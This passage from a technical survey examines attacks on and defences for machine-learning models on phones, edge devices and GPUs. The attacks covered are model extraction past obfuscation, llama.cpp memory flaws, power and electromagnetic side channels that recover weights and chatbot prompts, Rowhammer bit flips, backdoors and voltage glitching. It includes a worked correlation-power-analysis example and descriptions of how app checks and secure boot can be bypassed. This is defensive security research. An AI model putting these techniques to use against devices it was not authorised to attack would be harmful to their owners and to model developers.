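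The fall to 52.52% probably overstates the benefit. This measure counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original, but different weights can produce the same result, just as 1.5 times 4 equals 3 times 2. An attacker who copies all the altered layers gets a model that gives almost exactly the same answers and can also be used to compute gradients. The paper tested DynaMO mainly against an attack designed for the older tool and against ordinary file readers, not against an attacker who knew how DynaMO worked and was trying to undo it.

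Another approach is to remove the model file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) introduces CustomDLCoder, which translates a model into ordinary program code so that developers can apply established software protection to it. An attacker can no longer find a model file in the app, but the code still performs the same calculations, and Huang and colleagues report that other researchers have reconstructed trainable models from compiled programs.

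### Tying the model to one app

A company can also try to make a stolen model useless outside its own app. Hua, Li and Wang's *MMGuard* does this by subtracting secret numbers from some of the weights. If a weight is 0.41 and its secret number is 0.90, the file contains −0.49. The genuine app generates the same secret numbers from a short signature and adds them back during inference. In another app, the model gives mostly wrong answers. When the app loads the model, MMGuard also compares the model's fingerprint with a stored value and stops if they differ.

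In tests on five image classifiers, loading the model took roughly 50% to 70% longer, an average of 449 milliseconds. Each inference took at most 3% longer. A phone user would hardly notice the loading delay when opening the app, but a program that reloads the model for every picture would be delayed each time.

MMGuard automatically protected 37 real apps. Hua and colleagues say they tried it on 58, while Huang and colleagues put the total at 43, so the success rate was either 64% or 86%. Most failures involved file formats or layer types that the tool could not handle.

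These checks are vulnerable because they run on the phone itself. An attacker can remove the fingerprint comparison from their copy of the app, or wait until the app has restored the weights and record them. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the signature on a server or in protected hardware. This makes the signature harder to steal from storage, but doesn't protect the weights if the app later restores them into ordinary memory.

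| Tool | Extra time per inference | Extra memory | Other cost | How an attacker can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | About 1% | About 20% | App grows by 3.2–59.8 MB | Record the weights while the model runs |
| DynaMO | About 1% on a phone | 28.1% | Developers must rebuild the model-running software | Copy the altered layers as a working whole |
| MMGuard | Up to 3% | Not reported | Loading takes roughly 50–70% longer | Remove the check or record the restored weights |

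### The protected model must still give the right answer

With all these tools, the app must still produce correct answers on the attacker's phone, so the phone must hold everything needed to produce them. Huang and colleagues note that obfuscation therefore leaves something to recover during normal inference, and that authorisation checks depend on code an attacker can modify. Hardware isolation is meant to avoid these weaknesses by moving part of the calculation out of the phone owner's reach.

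An attacker who can't read any of the model's weights can still train an imitation on the app's answers, without the query limits that a cloud service can set. A phone that classifies a picture in 20 milliseconds could label a million pictures in under six hours, and none of these queries would reach the company's server.

Obfuscation can be worth using on a phone, since it defeats off-the-shelf tools and may lead a casual thief to choose another app. The company can also randomise the model differently in each release, so the attacker has to repeat some of the work. But one skilled person is enough to extract a model and share it, so the most valuable models belong on a server.

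### When a copied model endangers other users

Someone who extracts a model from their own phone does not gain control of anyone else's phone. To mislead another person's app, they also have to get a doctored input to it or persuade that person to install an altered version. Android accepts an update only if it has a valid signature from the original developer, so an attacker usually can't replace the genuine app with a modified copy. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on inputs less practical than extracting and modifying a model on the attacker's own phone, because phone users normally decide what their apps receive.

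This objection to treating every exposed model as an immediate danger to its users holds for an app that examines photographs of its owner's skin. It is weaker for a doorbell, because a stranger can hold anything in front of the camera. An attacker can use the copy of the model on their own phone to make a picture that misleads it, then print the picture and show it to somebody else's doorbell.

In some apps, an attacker can benefit from altering the model on their own phone. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection, which checks whether the camera is filming a real person or a photograph, in 872 of the 1,468 apps they studied. Banks and lenders use it to confirm customers' identities. A fraudster who alters this model could apply for a loan in someone else's name. A lender would be unwise to approve a loan just because the phone reports that the check succeeded.

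### Flaws in the software that runs the model

A runtime is the program that loads a model file and performs its calculations. Flaws in it can endanger the device's owner as well as the model. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a widely used runtime for language models. Popular programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All rely on it, as do many Android apps. Tokarev and Itach, from the security company Cyera, presented the vulnerabilities at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in August.

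The runtime is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory by hand. Tokarev and Itach looked for mistakes in three places:

- **The link between an Android app and the runtime.** If a user closes a chat while the model is still writing, one part of the program may release memory that another part is still using. An attacker who gets their own data into that space could take control of the app and read its private files.
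- **The built-in web server.** An optional feature unloads the model after a period without requests. A request that arrives at the wrong moment can make the server use memory it has already released. The server requires no login by default.
- **The model file.** Its header states how much data follows. If the header promises 1,000 numbers and the file contains ten, a runtime that doesn't check will read past the end.

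When the researchers checked on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both server flaws, which each had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The researchers said they had been unable to complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and published their own patches. The Android flaw was in sample code that dozens of projects had copied. Correcting the original does not change those copies, so each developer has to update their own app.

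Similar problems have appeared before. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported in 2024 that a specially made model file could run an attacker's code through llama.cpp. According to a Black Hat conference presentation, seven flaws were found in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025, and several reports waited months for a response.

These flaws don't affect the person detector, which doesn't need a language-model runtime, but they would matter if the doorbell company added a local chatbot to its app. The app could then check each model file for the company's signature before the runtime opens it. Rejecting files without the signature would block malicious files from strangers, but not attacks through prompts or badly timed requests. The app could also run the model in a separate process that can't access the user's pictures or passwords. This would take some extra memory,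 but an attacker who exploited the runtime would need a second flaw to reach that data.

An intruder who already has access to a computer can also misuse a model without exploiting a flaw in its runtime. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) used the language model built into Chrome to search for sensitive files without contacting an outside AI service.

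## Recovering weights and prompts from power use and radio emissions

An attacker who buys the microcontroller doorbell may find its memory locked, so that neither software nor a debugging cable can read out the weights. But the chip still has to calculate with them, and its power draw varies slightly with the numbers it handles, because switching a stored bit between 0 and 1 takes a little electric charge. The resulting currents also create a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. Encrypting the stored model does not prevent either leak, because the chip calculates with the decrypted weights.

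Physical possession matters because the attacker needs many clean measurements. Someone who buys the device can open the case, put a probe millimetres from the processor and run the model for weeks on pictures they choose. They measure the chip without disturbing it or connecting anything to its memory.

An attacker can sometimes measure power without touching the device. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can rewire, and a circuit in one part of the chip can sense voltage changes caused by a circuit in another part. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, used such a sensor to identify which of eight versions of an accelerator was running on the same FPGA. They could tell, with more than 95% accuracy, how many bits each weight had and how many calculations ran in parallel,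 but they did not try to recover the weights.

### Finding a weight by correlation

To add up a layer's weighted inputs, the chip keeps a running sum, which starts at $z_0 = 0$ and changes by one product at a time:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a secret weight and $x_i$ is an input that the attacker knows, such as the brightness of a pixel. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the power draw should vary from one input to the next, and checks the prediction against the measurements. The simplest way to predict power is the Hamming-weight model, which assumes that power rises with the number of 1s in the binary form of the running sum.

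Suppose the attacker knows that the first weight is either 3 or 5, and measures the power for four different inputs:

| Input | 3 × input, in binary | Number of 1s | 5 × input, in binary | Number of 1s | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 101 | 2 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 1111 | 4 | 11001 | 3 | 24.1 |
| 7 | 10101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 | 22.0 |

The measurements rise and fall with the predictions for a weight of 3 (a correlation of 0.99) but not with those for a weight of 5 (−0.11), so the weight is almost certainly 3. The attacker can then calculate the running sum after the first step and test candidates for the next weight. Recovering a filter with nine 8-bit weights this way takes at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, compared with up to $256^9$ if the attacker guessed all nine together.

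Real measurements also contain noise from the rest of the chip, which hides the pattern until the attacker has enough traces. As a rule of thumb, if the correlation halves, the attacker needs four times as many traces. A related model, Hamming distance, counts the bits that change when a new sum overwrites the old one, and often predicts power use better.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Researchers first used this method to steal encryption keys from devices such as smart cards. In 2019 Batina and colleagues applied it to neural networks on microcontrollers in an attack called CSI-NN. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) credits CSI-NN with fully reverse-engineering an unknown network from electromagnetic measurements. The attack recovered the layers and weights, and identified the operation between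 layers partly from how long that operation took.

A microcontroller is a convenient target because it does only a few calculations at a time. An accelerator does many at once, and the attacker's measurement mixes them together. Brosch and colleagues tested this with 8-bit weights on an FPGA that they could set to run any number of multiplications in parallel. About 20,000 traces of the whole chip's power identified the correct weights when there was a single multiplier, but 100,000 traces were not enough when there were eight or more. In a simulation without noise, the limit was about 15 parallel multipliers. Beyond that, the attacker needs a probe small enough to pick up signals from only part of the chip.

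Attacks on weights usually assume that the attacker already knows how the network is built. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) recovers this information from Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator. It identifies each layer's type, size, filter settings and activation function (the operation applied to the layer's results), but not the weights. NC State, the researchers' university, says they told Google about the vulnerability. An attacker could skip this step for the person detector, whose structure is public because it comes from a benchmark.

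*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovers weights from the GPUs in NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The researchers studied an identical board to learn where to put a probe and when each weight affected the signal. They then attacked a variant of EfficientNet, an image classifier.

Collecting the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit floating-point weights, and one day on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, gives a total of around 15 million traces for the Jetson Nano. Aligning the traces took another day or two, and each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. At six minutes each, a network with 11 million weights would take about 125 years on one machine, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. NVIDIA acknowledged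 the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reduced the number of traces needed. It attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. One instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. *Kraken* adds up the predicted power for all 16 results, rather than predicting it for one and treating the rest as noise. It can also combine several moments in each trace, because the GPU reuses the same weight as a filter moves across the picture.

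The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. Combining three moments reduced the number for one weight to just over 10,000. However, the researchers set most of the inputs to zero so that only one weight affected each result. That would be harder in deeper layers, whose inputs come from the previous layer.

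*Kraken* also reports a test in which an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU, with glass in between, picked up signals related to the weights of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers tried to identify three weights, each from 5,106 candidates, assuming they already knew the neighbouring weights. After 2 million traces, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The researchers say the attack is not yet practical at this distance, but they could easily count how many tokens the model generated.

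### Why a network is harder to recover than an encryption key

*BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* left open whether an attacker could recover every layer of a trained network. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and found that full recovery is much harder than the earlier results suggest. Three of them had also worked on both earlier attacks.

The researchers simulated an ideal attacker who sees the noise-free signal that the power model predicts. This shows how much of the difficulty comes from the network itself. They counted how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original, and compared this with AES, a standard cipher. All the networks classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

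| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

A model's depth affected how hard it was to copy much more than its size did. ResNet-18 has only about 13% more weights than VGG-11, but ten times as many traces were not enough to copy it. Renting the computing power for that failed attempt would cost more than $5,000.

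This is partly because a classifier discards information as it turns thousands of pixel values into one label, so the numbers in its later layers tend to vary less from picture to picture. Correlation analysis can't distinguish two candidate weights if their input hardly changes, and a weight whose input is always zero has no effect on power use. A cipher is easier to attack in this respect because its designers try to make the intermediate values look random.

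Qaiss and colleagues partly overcame this by using photographs, which produced more varied numbers in the deeper layers than the random pixels of earlier attacks. For each weight, they also chose the position in the picture where its input varied most. When they used one fixed position for VGG-11, the attack failed even with 40,000 traces.

Rounding is the other major obstacle. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the running sum is 50.0 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.41 gives 50.41 and a weight of 0.42 gives 50.42, but the computer stores both as 50.4, so the power measurement can't reveal which weight it used. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with the nearest other value that 16-bit arithmetic can represent. The two gave the same result for about a quarter of inputs for the first weight in a sum, about half for the second, and almost all near the end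 of a long sum.

Adding a small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000, and doubling the noise raised it to about 400,000. To estimate a realistic level, the researchers increased the simulated noise until it reproduced *BarraCUDA*'s results, which took more than 200 times the noise used in the 200,000-trace case.

*BarraCUDA* recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second layer's from 12.24 million traces. The conditions were favourable, because the network had random weights and the attacker was given the correct earlier values at each step. When the network was trained and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier guesses, the same number of traces yielded only 34% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's.

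### Why an approximate copy is easier

The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces classified pictures as accurately as the original, but many of its weights were slightly wrong. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly. A thief rarely needs an exact copy of a model, unlike an encryption key, which is usually useless if one bit is wrong.

Rounding hides the exact weight from the attacker, but it also makes small mistakes harmless. If weights of 0.41 and 0.42 nearly always lead to the same stored sum, a copy with the wrong weight will nearly always give the same answer. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the sums returned to their original values within a few steps. Replacing negative numbers with zero also removes errors, because −0.3 and −0.4 both become 0. An attacker can't recover weights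 whose inputs are always zero, but the copy works without them.

When the approximate copy was made from 5,000 noise-free traces, adversarial examples built on it misled the original about as often as examples built with the true weights. An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those and train the rest on their own pictures. This takes less data than training from scratch and produces more effective adversarial examples.

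These results probably make small devices look safer than they are. The simulated networks all used 16-bit floating-point numbers, while the person detector uses 8-bit integers. The detector's running sums are exact, so weights of 53 and 54 give different sums unless the input is zero. Qaiss and colleagues say that such models may be easier to attack but did not test any. A slow microcontroller that does only a few calculations at a time also produces a clearer signal than a GPU. But the detector has 28 layers, more than ResNet-18, and its later layers still have the problem of low variety.

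The detector's slowness also gives some protection. On a board that takes 0.66 seconds per picture, collecting 200,000 traces would take about 37 hours, and 12 million would take about three months. A determined competitor might wait three months, especially since the weights recovered from one device are the same ones the whole fleet uses.

### Reading a chatbot's words

Someone who steals weights this way usually measures a device they own. An attacker can also measure someone else's device to learn what its owner is doing. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* with Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. They put a magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor.

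The attack focuses on the model's last layer, which turns the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, into scores for 128,256 possible tokens. The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, long enough to measure in detail. The researchers recorded 120,750 traces on their own device while the model produced 50 health- and privacy-related words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted each trace into a picture of its frequencies over time and trained an image classifier to recognise the words.

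The classifier identified the word correctly in 97.2% of new traces. It was already right 89% of the time with 250 training traces per word. Converting the signal to pictures was essential, because networks given the raw signal were right only 5% to 7% of the time.

Choosing among 50 known words is much easier than recovering ordinary text. A second version of the attack estimated the hidden state and used the model's public table to score the whole vocabulary. For words it had trained on, it found the right token 94.3% of the time. For new words, the best version put the right token among its top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, but never among its top five. Such guesses could reveal that a conversation is about medicine without revealing what the user said.

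The hidden state also contains information about the prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct prompts from it. In 1,024 tests, each prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by a secret word, and the reconstruction contained that word 88.7% of the time. The result is more impressive because the reconstruction model had not trained on this wording, but the prompts contained little besides the secret word, and recovering a private conversation would be much harder.

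The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the computer to mark the right moment in each trace. A real attacker would have neither advantage and would also have to hide a probe close to the processor while somebody else used the device. That seems more feasible with an unattended terminal in a clinic than with a phone in someone's pocket.

### Masking and shuffling

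Masking splits each secret number into random shares inside the chip, much as multiparty computation splits data between servers. The device could split the 8-bit weight 53 into 190 and 119, which add to 309, or 53 after subtracting 256. It picks new shares for each inference, so the power at any one moment depends on a random number and no longer correlates with the weight.

The chip can add shares and multiply them by known numbers while working on each share separately. Replacing negative numbers with zero is harder, because the chip has to find the sign of the total without combining the shares. In one hardware design, the chip's area multiplied by its delay was between 4.7 and 5.4 times the unprotected figure. An attacker can still combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share, but this usually takes many more traces.

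The doorbell company can't add this kind of hardware to a chip it buys ready-made. It could mask the calculation in software, but the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes masking as impractical on microcontrollers.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs the same calculations in a new random order each time, so the attacker doesn't know when it uses a particular weight. If there are 100 possible positions, the device uses the weight at any given moment in only one trace in 100. The correlation at that moment falls to about a hundredth of its original value, so the attacker needs roughly 10,000 times as many traces.

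The attacker can recover much of that loss by adding up the signal from all 100 positions. The total always includes the weight's contribution, along with noise from the other 99 positions, so the correlation falls only to about a tenth. The attacker then needs about 100 times as many traces as without shuffling, rather than 10,000 times as many.

An attacker can also try to recover the random order itself. The usual routine for picking it includes a division whose power use depends on the random numbers, and researchers have exploited this on a microcontroller. Someone who knows the order can undo the shuffling in each trace and continue the attack. Masking the division stops this leak and adds little time, since the device picks an order only once per layer.

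### Several interchangeable versions of each layer

Neither defence fits an accelerator like the Edge TPU. Its circuits are fixed, it performs many calculations at once, and it has no instruction for choosing between two alternatives. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind *TPUXtract*, moves most of the defensive work to the training cluster.

The developer trains several versions of each layer. For every batch of examples, the training program picks one version of each layer at random and updates only those, so every version learns to work with every version of the other layers. An extra term in the training objective encourages the versions of a layer to have different weights. During each inference, the device picks one version of each layer at random. With two versions of each of ten layers, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, and the attacker's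 traces come from a mixture of them.

Kurian and colleagues tested the result with a standard leakage test, which compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average signals for the fixed and the random inputs, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances, and $n$ is the number of traces of each kind. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Switching between versions leaves the difference in averages about the same but increases the variance, which lowers the score.

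| Model and protected layers | Versions | Drop in peak leakage score | Accuracy change, in percentage points | Training time per pass | Inference time | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, both layers | 2 | 2% in first layer, 68% in second | +0.6 | 1.9× | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| CIFAR-10, all layers | 2 | 10% in first layer, 48–93% in others | −0.5 | 2.4× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet, first two layers | 3 | 71% in first layer, 49% in second | −0.3 | 2.7× | 3.2× | 1.04× |

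The scores were still far above 4.5. In the second layer of the digit classifier, for example, the peak fell from 312 to 101. An attacker whose signal weakened by the same factor would need about 9.5 times as many traces, and each would take 3.4 times as long to collect. At that rate, ten days of measurement would become almost a year. The researchers measured leakage but did not test how many traces an attacker would need.

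A stronger setting, with eight versions whose weights were much further apart, brought most of the digit classifier's second layer below the threshold of 4.5. That layer's peak stayed slightly above it, and the first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 for the digit results in the table. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4 would become about 9 with five times as many. A result below the threshold therefore shows only that the leak is hard to detect with that number of traces.

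An attacker might also learn to tell from a trace which version is running, sort the traces by version and attack one version at a time. Recovering one version of each layer would be enough, because training has made the versions interchangeable.

Much of the slowdown occurs because the Edge TPU can't run only the selected version. For convolutional layers, which slide filters across a picture, it has to calculate every version and then multiply the unwanted results by zero. A microcontroller can skip the unwanted versions, as Kurian and colleagues suggest for more flexible hardware. Two complete versions of the person detector would take up 650 KB, about a third of the reference board's storage, and the detector should run almost as fast as it would with one. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works on a microcontroller, but it would suit a company that can't change its chips.

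The method protects only the weights, so it would not stop someone from eavesdropping on a chatbot's inputs. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest metal shielding, shuffling the final multiplication or masking the hidden state, but tested none of them. Shielding does little against a thief who owns the device, because the thief can remove the shielding. It is more useful when the owner is the victim, because an eavesdropper would have to open the case without the owner noticing.

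## Corrupting a model by flipping bits in memory

An attacker can disturb a chip as well as measure it, to corrupt a stored weight or a step in a calculation. The harm from one wrong bit depends on which bit it is and how the model stores its numbers.

### What one flipped bit does

A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that form a number $e$, and ten fraction bits that form a number $m$. Its value is

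$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times (1 + m/1024).$$

For a weight of 0.5, $e$ is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes $2^{15}$ = 32,768. If the other terms in the sum are around 1, this weight dominates the sum. Flipping the last fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

A single bit flip can't change an 8-bit whole number nearly as much. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64 down to 1, so the worst flip moves a weight by 128 steps. The weight from the quantisation example, 0.4137 stored as 53, would become −75, or about −0.59. That is a large error for one weight, but the model already contains weights of that size.

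Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared how models stored in different number formats withstand bit flips. They loaded the weights of four image classifiers into a 4 MB memory chip, hit it with one electromagnetic pulse, and ran the damaged models on a separate GPU. The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format. The floating-point models lost almost all their accuracy. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights turned into NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The 8-bit version of VGG-11, a relatively large network, still classified around 70% of pictures correctly, roughly as many as before the pulse. Small models have less redundancy, and in an earlier experiment that Breier and colleagues cite, pulses lowered the accuracy of lightweight 8-bit models by up to 40%.

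Quantisation therefore gives edge models some protection against random faults, but much less against faults an attacker chooses. *SBFA* (2025) cites an attack that badly damaged 8-bit language models with three to ten selected bit flips, and presents a method that needs only one.

Some attackers don't have to select individual bits, because quantised models keep a few numbers at higher precision. For example, the bias, a constant that the model adds to a weighted sum, is often a 32-bit integer. Flipping its top bit moves it by about two billion steps. These steps are smaller than those of the weights, but the error can still make part of the network give the same output for every picture.

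*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) found that in ResNet-18, a random bit flip among the high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. In the six image and speech networks tested, 8-bit numbers made up 90% to 99.8% of the stored bits, so random faults rarely hit the high-precision numbers. An attacker who knows the model's structure can target the high-precision numbers without knowing any weights.

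### Rowhammer on a rented GPU

The main memory in servers, personal computers and phones is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often between refreshes that some cells in neighbouring rows change value. The program can do this even if it doesn't have permission to access those neighbouring rows.

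Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. An attacker therefore tests the memory first, then tries to get the victim's data placed in weak cells. Many newer chips give extra refreshes to the neighbours of rows that a program opens unusually often, but they can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed this defence.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns using it, with error correction switched off. In four sections of the memory, the researchers found only eight bits that they could flip. They tried four of them on image classifiers with 16-bit weights, shifting each model's position in memory up to 50 times to hit different weights. This took about half an hour per model. Two of the bits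 lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and the worst result for one of those was:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

The attack needed only eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The other two bit flips were in the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

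Error-correcting memory, or ECC, would have prevented this. It keeps extra bits for each block of data, which let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. Some companies prefer to avoid this overhead. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

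*GPUBreach* also changed the target of the attack from the model to the tables that determine which program may use which part of GPU memory. By corrupting these tables, the attacker could read other users' weights, or reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in a shared software library. Checking a fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed the altered instruction.

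ECC turned out to be only a partial defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off, compared with about 16 for *GPUHammer*. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. NVIDIA's ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it may treat three as a single flip and change the wrong bit. With ECC on, the researchers could still crash an A6000 about once an hour, and they also carried out the host takeover described earlier.

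NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The notice advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing network. It also advises them to watch for memory errors and review how customers share GPUs. An IOMMU makes a takeover harder, but the attack in *GPUBreach* succeeded with one switched on.

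The doorbell company's L4 uses GDDR6 memory, like the A6000, but belongs to a newer generation. *GPUThor* produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 GPUs it tested, or on GPUs with HBM, the memory used in large data-centre GPUs. A better access pattern might still flip bits on these GPUs.

### Ordinary memory and integrated GPUs

Edge computers and phones usually have one pool of memory for everything, so a malicious program could use Rowhammer to add a backdoor to a running model. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a desktop computer with three ordinary DDR4 memory modules. Earlier attackers chose which bits to flip and then looked for memory where those bits could be flipped, but hammering a row usually flips other bits too. *ROBBIN* maps the weak cells first, then builds the backdoor from the flips the module produces.

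With an 8-bit ResNet-20, the attack needed only 70 to 86 bit flips across 13 to 16 4 KB memory pages. A patch in the corner of a picture then made the model output the attacker's chosen label about 90% of the time, while accuracy on normal pictures fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. However, the patch was already a good adversarial example and, on one memory module, fooled the undamaged 8-bit model 62% of the time, so the flips caused only part of the effect.

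The flips exist only in working memory, so scanning the model file would not reveal them, and restarting the program and loading a fresh copy of the model removes the backdoor.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to a GPU built into an Intel processor. The processor loads the weights, and the GPU reads them from the same memory without making its own copy. A program on the processor can therefore corrupt a model that runs on the GPU without having access to the GPU itself. Across three networks in two number formats, the backdoor worked 84% to 90% of the time. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.5 to 11 percentage points, and a drop at the upper end would be easy to notice.

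Both attacks require the attacker to know the model, run a program on the same machine and map that machine's weak memory in advance. Roy and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a service that stays on the same hardware for a long time. *BridgeHammer* also assumes that the attacker can pause the victim's program at two precise moments. On Linux, an ordinary program can normally pause only programs that belong to the same user, so separate accounts might block this version of the attack. The researchers tested one Intel computer and left NVIDIA's Jetson boards for future work.

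An attacker who only wants to break a model needs less information. Abumandour and colleagues also ran their attack on a server with DDR4 memory, where one target was an 8-bit person detector much like the doorbell company's. An average of about five bit flips reduced its typical accuracy from 85.4% to 50.2%, no better than random guessing. The attack did not require the weights, and it took about half a minute once the researchers had mapped the memory.

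The microcontroller doorbell is a poor target for Rowhammer because it keeps the model in flash storage and uses static memory instead of the DRAM that Rowhammer exploits. It also runs only the company's software, so an attacker would first have to find a way to run a program on it. Someone with physical possession of the doorbell can attack it more directly.

### Glitching a device by hand

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and each calculation has to finish before the next tick. In clock glitching, the attacker inserts a tick too early, so the chip may store an unfinished result. Voltage glitching briefly disturbs the power supply, which can slow the circuits enough that they miss a normal tick. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) lists skipped instructions, corrupted data and bypassed security checks as effects of voltage glitches.

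Researchers have used several kinds of fault to change a network's answer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes an experiment that used a laser to make the chip in an Arduino Uno skip instructions and misclassify its input. The attack took five to 15 faults and became less effective as the network grew. Breier and colleagues cite a later experiment on a more modern microcontroller, where skipping a single instruction was enough. But such a fault may affect only one picture, and a burglar who can open a doorbell camera could disconnect its battery instead.

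Secure boot is a more valuable target. A glitch can make the processor skip the instruction that halts start-up when the software's signature is wrong. The doorbell then runs the attacker's software, which can copy the weights or replace the model. Oesch and colleagues note that attackers can also use power glitches to get past software protections and extract the firmware.

Glitching is imprecise, but the attacker can restart the device as often as necessary. If one glitch in 10,000 works and each attempt takes a second, the average wait is less than three hours. *BarkBeetle* (2025) used glitching against a simple model on the RP2350, an inexpensive microcontroller, and had to search for the right timing. It also turned off the chip's glitch detector, so the result does not show how well the detector works.

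Software can sometimes cause similar faults without anyone touching the device. Modern processors let the operating system adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power. CLKSCREW, published in 2017, abused these controls to break TrustZone on a phone, and Plundervolt did the same to Intel's SGX in 2020. Both attacks required control of the operating system, and TEEs are meant to protect against attackers who have that control. Oesch and colleagues describe both as historical results on specific implementations, but the attacks show that a TEE's protection can depend on controls outside it.

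### What each defence costs

Separating tenants works well against Rowhammer attacks on another customer's data, but the customer pays for a larger share of the hardware. The attack in *GPUHammer* could not have reached a neighbour's model across NVIDIA's hardware partitions, or in confidential mode, which gives a whole GPU to one customer.

A phone can't easily separate its apps this way, but it could avoid putting weights on vulnerable pages. These pages made up 7% to 61% of memory on the modules Roy and colleagues tested. Avoiding them all could waste a lot of memory for a large model, but the person detector needs only about 80 pages. The harder part would be mapping the weak cells on every phone.

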